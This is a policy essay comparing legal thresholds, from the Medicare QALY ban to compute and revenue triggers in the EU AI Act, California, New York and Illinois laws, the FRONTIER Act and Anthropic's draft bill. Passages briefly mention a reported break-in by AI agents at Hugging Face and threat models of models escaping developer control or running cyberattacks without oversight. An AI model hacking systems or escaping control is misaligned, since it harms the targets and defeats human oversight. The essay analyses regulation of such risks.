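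A legislature can improve the record of officials' decisions by requiring detailed explanations. If Medicare had to publish the studies that influenced each negotiated price and how much weight each one had, outsiders could check whether prices followed cost per QALY. Officials might still omit their real reasons, but they would find it harder to justify a consistent pattern across many drugs on other grounds.

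The person best placed to sue may work inside the organisation. Drivers who were speeding rarely know about a ticket quota and have little reason to look for one. Police officers know about the quota, and those punished for missing it can sue over the harm to themselves. Under the QALY ban, a patient may never learn why an insurer or agency rejected a drug. A manufacturer is more likely to find out, but it would sue to protect its sales and might not bother if the drug earned little.

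Lawmakers most easily neglect the replacement test. An employer that may not adjust scores by race can use the original scores, but a Medicare official who may not use a QALY threshold still has to decide whether a treatment is worthwhile, and "reasonable and necessary" provides no unit for comparing a longer life with a healthier one. Officials can more easily follow the forbidden number and describe the result in other terms when the replacement is vague.

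Bans are also easier to enforce when they cover something visible. In 1974 Congress prohibited safety standards from requiring an ignition interlock, or accepting one as a way to comply. The interlock stopped a car's engine from starting unless the seatbelts were fastened, and checking whether a standard allows one is easy. Even this ban may have made regulators too cautious. The road safety agency in State Farm grouped continuous seatbelts, which stay attached, with the unpopular interlock and feared a similar public reaction. The Supreme Court found no basis for equating the two, since a continuous belt doesn't interfere with driving the car. Researchers who avoid every measure of quality of life because Congress banned one use of QALYs would be making a similar mistake.

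### Who can be bound

A legislature can bind the agencies it creates. If Congress forbids the Health Secretary to use a threshold, a president cannot lawfully order the Secretary to use it. A state legislature can bind its own agencies in the same way, as Oklahoma's did in 2020 when it barred them from using cost-per-QALY thresholds.

Congress can also limit what states do by regulating private companies directly and preventing states from imposing different rules on them, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. But it can't order a state legislature to pass a law or refrain from passing one. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because it regulated state legislatures rather than private conduct.

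The federal government can also enforce a ban through funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state's Medicaid plan must meet a wide range of federal standards, and a state that fails to meet them risks losing federal funds. Kat Cammack's 2025 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would add the QALY ban to the requirements for state Medicaid plans. States could in theory avoid the ban by leaving Medicaid, but they depend heavily on its funding.

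Patients may find it difficult to enforce a condition on funding. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue South Carolina under a Medicaid provision that lets them choose their provider, because Congress had not clearly given them a right to sue. Patients might face the same objection if a state broke a QALY ban, unless Congress expressly allowed them to sue. Enforcement would then depend on the federal health department's willingness to withhold money, and withholding it could hurt the patients the ban was meant to protect.

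A future Congress could abolish section 1182(e), make an exception for one programme, or write a limit of $100,000 per QALY into Medicare law. The Supreme Court recognised in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that a legislature can generally repeal whatever an earlier legislature had the power to enact. In 2019, while section 1182(e) was in force, the House passed H.R. 3, which included a cap based on foreign prices. Had the bill become law, its specific pricing instructions would probably have prevailed over section 1182(e) wherever the two conflicted.

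Cammack's bill would forbid waivers "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but those words would bind only agencies and states. Congress could remove them by an ordinary vote. Supporters of a ban can make repeal politically difficult, and any existing law is hard to change because the House, the Senate and usually the president must agree. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent a later Congress from repealing the rule.

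## How AI laws use compute and capability to trigger duties

Section 1182(e) forbids Medicare to decide by a fixed number, whereas AI laws in the European Union and three US states start with a fixed threshold for training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. The example model described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, would face extra duties in the EU but none under the state laws. The laws also differ in whether a developer may argue that the threshold misclassifies its model.

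### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Their developers must test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

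Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the figure as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, left the figure unchanged.

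Article 52 lets developers contest the presumption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer of the example model might submit benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays in the class, though the developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

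Because the presumption is about capabilities but the rebuttal is about risk, a developer with a very capable model might try to argue that good safeguards make it safe. This argument looks weak because Article 52 refers to characteristics of the model itself, and many safeguards, such as filters and checks on users, are separate from the model.

The Commission can also designate a model that took less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, and how many people use it. If a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train but matched the leading models on benchmarks, the Commission could cite the scores as a reason for designating it. The scores are only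 evidence, because Annex XIII sets no passing score and gives the criteria no weights.

One item in Annex XIII sets a numerical threshold: the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption doesn't decide whether the Commission designates the model, but it could help justify a designation. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

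The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It can also add benchmarks and indicators this way. Either change must be necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block it by objecting within three months. The Commission could probably use a delegated act to introduce a benchmark score as a second presumption, without a new statute.

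The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. General-purpose models carry lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the model should also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and perform a wide range of tasks competently. A model below 10^23 can still qualify, and a model that only simulates the weather, for example, may not qualify even if it is above that figure.

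Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further for its own purposes, would use far less.

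All of these EU rules apply according to the characteristics of the model. They set no minimum revenue, so a startup that had never sold anything would be subject to the presumption if it trained its model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

### The three state laws

The US state laws use one threshold for the model and another for the company. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and later overhauled it. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Dunne (2026), at George Washington University, says the three appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set" with shared scope and definitions.

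A frontier model under these laws is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms the 10^26 threshold for Illinois. California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute into the later stages.

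The second threshold is annual gross revenue of more than $500 million. A frontier developer above it is a "large frontier developer". In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model it releases, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, covering all their frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

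Illinois also requires an independent audit of safety practices, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to Dunne. As in California, most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

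In California, a company with $100 million in annual revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but doesn't need a framework. If its revenue rises to $600 million, it needs both, although the model is the same. A company with $600 million in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has neither duty.

The AI developer Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it exempts startups and smaller companies, which Anthropic considered less likely to develop powerful models. This is a weak justification for the revenue threshold, because the threshold only affects companies that have already trained a frontier model, and those models are powerful by the law's definition. A better reason is that a small company may struggle to pay for a full compliance programme.

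New York's legislature had first passed a bill, in June 2025, that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Both conditions described the model, so a developer's other income did not affect whether its model was covered.

If the attorney general sues a developer under SB 53, the company can dispute the compute calculation or its revenue, but it can't avoid the law's duties by proving that its model is harmless. Officials also can't designate a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, even if tests show that it is dangerous.

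California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. This protects developers from sudden changes by officials, but it also keeps an outdated threshold in force until legislators replace it.

The state approach has wide support. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws as a de facto national framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

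### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the last action.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, also sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the duties of each tier.

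| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report for each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework; annual audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

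Adding a spending test is useful because an AI company can train very large models with investors' money long before it earns much. But the bill requires a developer to meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a company that spent $5 billion before selling anything would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

The bill is less clear than the EU guidelines about modified models. It counts the original training run and any further training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. If the original run counts, the startup's version is a frontier model. But the startup could argue that a frontier developer must have trained such a model itself, and that it only adjusted one. The startup would not take on the original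 developer's duties under the EU guidelines, because 10^22 is far less than a third of the original compute.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

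This one-way power is hard to reconcile with the instructions that accompany it. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, accounting for improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, the instructions would support a lower threshold, but only Congress could set it.

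States couldn't easily fill the gap either, because the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this provision targets.

A court could apply the *State Farm* test to an increase in the threshold, but it's hard to say who would bring the case. Developers exempted by the increase would have no reason to sue, and an advocacy group that thought the new threshold was too high might not have standing.

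The bill's strongest power depends only partly on compute. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

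Compute therefore determines which models the Secretary can suspend, but the Secretary must judge a model's risk to decide whether to suspend it. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. A developer would have much less opportunity to contest the 10^26 threshold itself.

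### Anthropic's proposals and the objection about startups

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers whose models require more than 10^25 operations if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

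Politico published a confidential draft bill by Anthropic on 16 October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of ideas "into legislative language" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the draft's 10^25 compute threshold. He wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

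Sacks has a point about the compute threshold taken alone. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the cost, but a well-funded startup could afford it. For 10^26 operations, the chip rental would cost about $140 million.

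The June framework's second condition addresses most of this objection. A startup that spent $14 million on a training run would not be covered unless it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, and few people would call a company that size small. The objection would be much stronger if the bill dropped that condition. The word "eventually" in the objection also matters, because the framework adjusts the revenue threshold only for inflation, so more companies will exceed it each year if AI revenues grow faster than prices.

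A lower compute threshold doesn't necessarily cover more companies. The table compares two imaginary developers whose revenue and spending have been the same for three years.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for its largest model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Annual spending on AI research and development | $3 billion | $800 million |
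| EU AI Act | Presumption applies | Presumption applies |
| State laws | Not covered | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic's June framework | Covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework give opposite results for both companies. Company B is closer to the startup that Sacks wants to protect, but the bill with the higher compute threshold would make Company B publish a framework and pay for an audit. Arguing about whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 is therefore not very informative without considering the financial conditions.

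Safety advocates complained instead that the draft would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

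The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it later. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The department also couldn't set standards for what counts as a safe model.

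Cimino defended a high standard for blocking models as a guard against abuse, but accepted that it must not be so high that the government never blocks one. The figures for deaths and damage came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

These harm figures are also thresholds, but nobody can calculate whether a model reaches them the way a developer calculates compute. An official would have to predict how many people a model might help to kill, and competent experts could easily disagree about whether the answer was 20 or 200.

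### Capability as the trigger

None of the AI laws described here imposes a duty when a model reaches a fixed benchmark score. The main rule in Article 51 comes closest. It classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, whatever its compute, and refers to evaluation with appropriate tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", without naming a benchmark or a score. A developer whose model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission, but must judge for itself whether the model is capable enough.

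Anthropic's framework would leave a capability threshold for later, on the grounds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use capability much more directly, by outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

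A trait can be a conclusive trigger even without a number, because a developer whose system has a listed trait would be breaking the law. But someone first has to establish that the system has the trait. Unlike a dispute about compute, a dispute about a trait would probably be about which tests to run and how to interpret them. The stakes would be much higher than in the EU, because the result would be a ban instead of a duty to test and report.

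Numerical capability thresholds could still enter the US system through developers' own documents. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to identify the risk thresholds they use to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they use the results to decide whether to release it. A company might write in its framework that it will withhold a model if access to it doubles novices' success rate in a simulated biological attack. The company would then have a legal duty to comply with its framework, even though Congress did not choose that number.

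The licensed organisations that assess very large developers would also use benchmarks. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if technical change made the methods obsolete. The tests could therefore change without a new statute, though developers might face different tests depending on which organisation they hired.

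These organisations would ultimately judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks that remain after safety measures. That test is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a benchmark score could be only part of the evidence that a model meets it.

### Triggers, presumptions and evidence

The main designs fall into four groups according to how much weight the number or test carries.

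| Role | Where it appears | What a developer can contest | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive trigger | 10^26 operations in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act; 10^25 in Anthropic's framework; "precursor" traits in the proposed ban | Whether it crossed the threshold or, under the ban, whether its system has the trait | Legislatures; under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also raise the threshold |
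| Rebuttable presumption | 10^25 operations in the AI Act | Whether the model presents systemic risk | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| Evidence for designation | Compute, benchmarks and other criteria in Annex XIII | The Commission's overall judgment | The Commission, by the same procedure |
| Indicator in guidance | 10^23 operations in the EU guidelines | Whether the model is general-purpose | The Commission, by revising the guidelines |

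The state laws provide no way to correct either kind of error in individual cases, but the EU can correct both. A developer can rebut the presumption if its large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a small model that is dangerous.

The EU's flexibility leaves developers below the threshold less certain of their duties. A developer whose model took 8 × 10^24 operations can be sure that it has no duties under SB 53, but it can't be sure that the Commission won't designate the model. This difference matters less while the strictest US duties are mainly to publish, report and undergo audits, because wrongly covering a harmless model then means some paperwork and fees for its developer. A fixed threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it barred a developer from releasing the model, and even the FRONTIER Act requires a separate finding of risk before the government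 can block a release.

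## What training compute tracks and what it misses

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as an easy first filter for picking out the few models that regulators should examine more closely. The case for this was strong in 2024 but is weaker now, because training some of the most capable models took less compute than the threshold US lawmakers chose to identify them.

### The case for compute as a first filter

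Compute is useful to regulators mainly because it has risen along with capability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that predict better also tend to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

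Training compute tracks particular skills less closely than it tracks general capability. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but performance jumped in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. That explanation may not matter much to a regulator, since a cyberattack also either works or fails. High training compute can suggest that a model is among the more capable ones without showing that it has acquired a specific dangerous skill.

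Training compute is easy to estimate in advance and check afterwards. Developers also have a reason not to cut compute just to stay below a threshold, because doing so usually produces a weaker model unless they also find a better method. Most universities and small companies fall outside the threshold because they can't afford large training runs.

Heim and Koessler want thresholds to give governments a view of risky models and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would generally leave the choice of safeguards to later tests of what the model can do. A law could require some safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. The state laws broadly fit this advice, since they mostly require developers to publish and report.

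### The critics of 2024 and the reply

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection that September when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones might give the public a false sense of security.

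Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's critique raised relevant problems but misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. They accept that capability evaluations and estimates of risk track danger better than compute does. But evaluators need a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release. They thought no other measure was as good as compute at identifying risky models early.

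A good answer to Newsom's argument about small models is that lawmakers can add another way to reach dangerous models that a threshold misses, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate models individually. His veto of SB 1047 left both large and small models uncovered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so Newsom could consistently have thought compute too crude for SB 1047 but good enough for SB 53.

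Wiener still prefers the earlier bill. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Because that threshold concerns incidents, the case is evidence that SB 53 requires too little of developers, not about whether 10^26 is the right figure for training compute.

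Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up better than Newsom's objection. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all, which would give regulators time to adjust. But within two years it had weakened a great deal.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks had put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise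 Costs* (2026).

The disclosure covers one company and gives no figure for any particular model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as writing that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and notes that the total includes the later stages of training. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26, and the disclosure's use of "most" suggests that at least a few did.

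Even so, a law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations now misses some models that were at the frontier when they were released. The effect of missing them depends on whether a duty applies to the model or to the company. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual AI revenue releases four models, trained with 4 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how many of these models each of four kinds of rule would cover, and how many each would cover if the company had never trained the largest.

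| Rule | Models covered | Without the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Each model above 10^25, as in the EU presumption | 4 | 3 |
| Each model above 10^26, as with California's transparency reports | 1 | 0 |
| All of a company's models once any of them exceeds 10^26 | 4 | 0 |
| All models of any company with large AI revenue or spending | 4 | 3 |

California requires a transparency report for each frontier model, so the company would publish one report instead of four, even if the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations were its most capable. The company as a whole must have a risk framework, but the framework only has to cover frontier models as the law defines them, so in practice it would leave out the three models without reports.

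The third kind of rule would fix this for any company with at least one very large model. But two companies with equally capable models could still have different duties just because one of them once did a larger training run. Only the last rule does not use compute.

California will have to consider the problem soon, because the first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify its result. Those criteria favour compute, but the threshold of 10^26 operations no longer reliably identifies frontier models.

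The choice will matter more if the duties become heavier. California is working towards mandatory safety standards, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps in November.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for the low totals. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would then take, two years later:

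10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

That is below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold of 10^25. At this rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months, so a capability that required 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need fewer than 10^25 around the end of 2026.

The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the same capability would fall from 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years, still above the EU threshold. Kaplan's disclosure fits the faster estimate more easily, but it doesn't establish the rate because it doesn't include how much compute equally capable models would have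 needed a year or two earlier.

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Gains measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how much less compute a smaller developer will need to catch up. If the smaller developer's efficiency improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, it would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is still below the EU threshold but closer to it.

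How a regulator should update a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. One meant to catch models with a particular dangerous capability should fall about sixfold a year, while one meant to catch the largest training runs of the day should rise about fourfold a year, the historical rate of growth. Starting from 10^26, the first policy would give 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and the second 1.6 × 10^27, almost 600 times as much. Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models it covers are safer than people feared, or a growing number of small developers who would struggle with the burden. Society may also get better at withstanding attacks that use AI.

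A reasonable argument for exempting cheaper models is that a dangerous capability usually appears first in a leading developer's model, so regulators can study it there and prepare defences before others can afford to copy it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar argument about responsible development at the frontier. But a compute threshold helps only if the first model with the capability exceeds it. If that model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the state laws would not require its developer to publish anything about it.

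### How many models cross each threshold

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

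| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models that cross each compute threshold also grows every year, so an agency that hired enough staff for the first year would soon fall behind. These counts are large compared with the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues wanted the thresholds to identify.

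The number of regulated models could differ from the forecast. The forecast includes some models that neither the EU nor the US would regulate, such as those available only in China, but leaves out versions that other companies have modified. It also relies on a database of notable models, which probably misses many less prominent ones. But if more developers find they can reach the frontier with smaller training runs, fewer models than forecast could exceed 10^26.

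Kumar and Manning count models, which outnumber developers. If 165 models came from 30 companies, an agency that supervised companies would review 30 sets of safety practices. A financial condition like the one in Anthropic's framework would reduce that number further. Overinclusion is a more serious problem for the EU than for the state laws, because the EU's presumption applies to each model regardless of the developer's revenue.

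Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far could keep the number of covered models stable without regular updates to the law. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

A relative threshold would have its own disadvantages. Developers might not know whether they were covered, because coverage would depend on how much compute a competitor had used, which companies often keep secret. Older models would also lose coverage as the record rose, even though they would be no less dangerous than before. And a relative threshold would not reliably solve the problem that Kaplan's disclosure raises. If the record were 2 × 10^27, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26 and would miss every frontier model trained with less compute than that.

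### Computation that the totals leave out

Two models with the same official compute total can differ greatly in what they can do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, described several reasons for this in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has an interest in the subject because it trains models that these laws cover, but most of the article's examples are public.

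Some stages of training add more capability per operation than others. OpenAI gave its model o1 extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from an earlier model, GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

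Kumar and Manning use an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o. On these figures, o1's total would be below 4.2 × 10^25, so both models would be above the EU threshold and below the American one. No compute threshold in force falls between the two totals. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after pretraining raised performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

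The total leaves out some computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Regulators typically count only the student's training, though much of what the student learns depends on the computation used to train the teacher. Developers use distillation because small models are faster and cheaper to run, so a low total is not in itself a sign of evasion.

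The totals also leave out compute for reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Some jurisdictions count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and others don't. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. If a developer used 8.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 25% to generate data, the EU's method would give a total of about 1.06 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention artificial data, so the same model could be below 10^26 there.

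Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring compute was not critical, because compute was growing about fourfold a year, but they called which stages to count an important question. The measurement method and the stages counted both matter more if many leading models are close to 10^26 operations.

Fine-tuning by other companies is harder to deal with. It can change what a model does with a small fraction of the original compute, so a threshold low enough to catch every important change would also catch many trivial ones. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Like the EU's one-third rule, this would have caught only very large modifications.

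Training compute excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can do more if it has tools such as web search or a coding environment, or if it can work on a problem for longer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools, without further training. For a widely used system, the computation used to answer users can eventually exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. Counting it toward the threshold would not help much, because it mostly reflects how popular a model is and a regulator would learn the figure only after release.

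### Whether a better early filter exists

Training compute figures allow comparisons between companies, and Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the models that took the most compute to train. It does not conclude that governments should abandon compute. Kaplan's disclosure makes Epoch AI's expectation less certain, although Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

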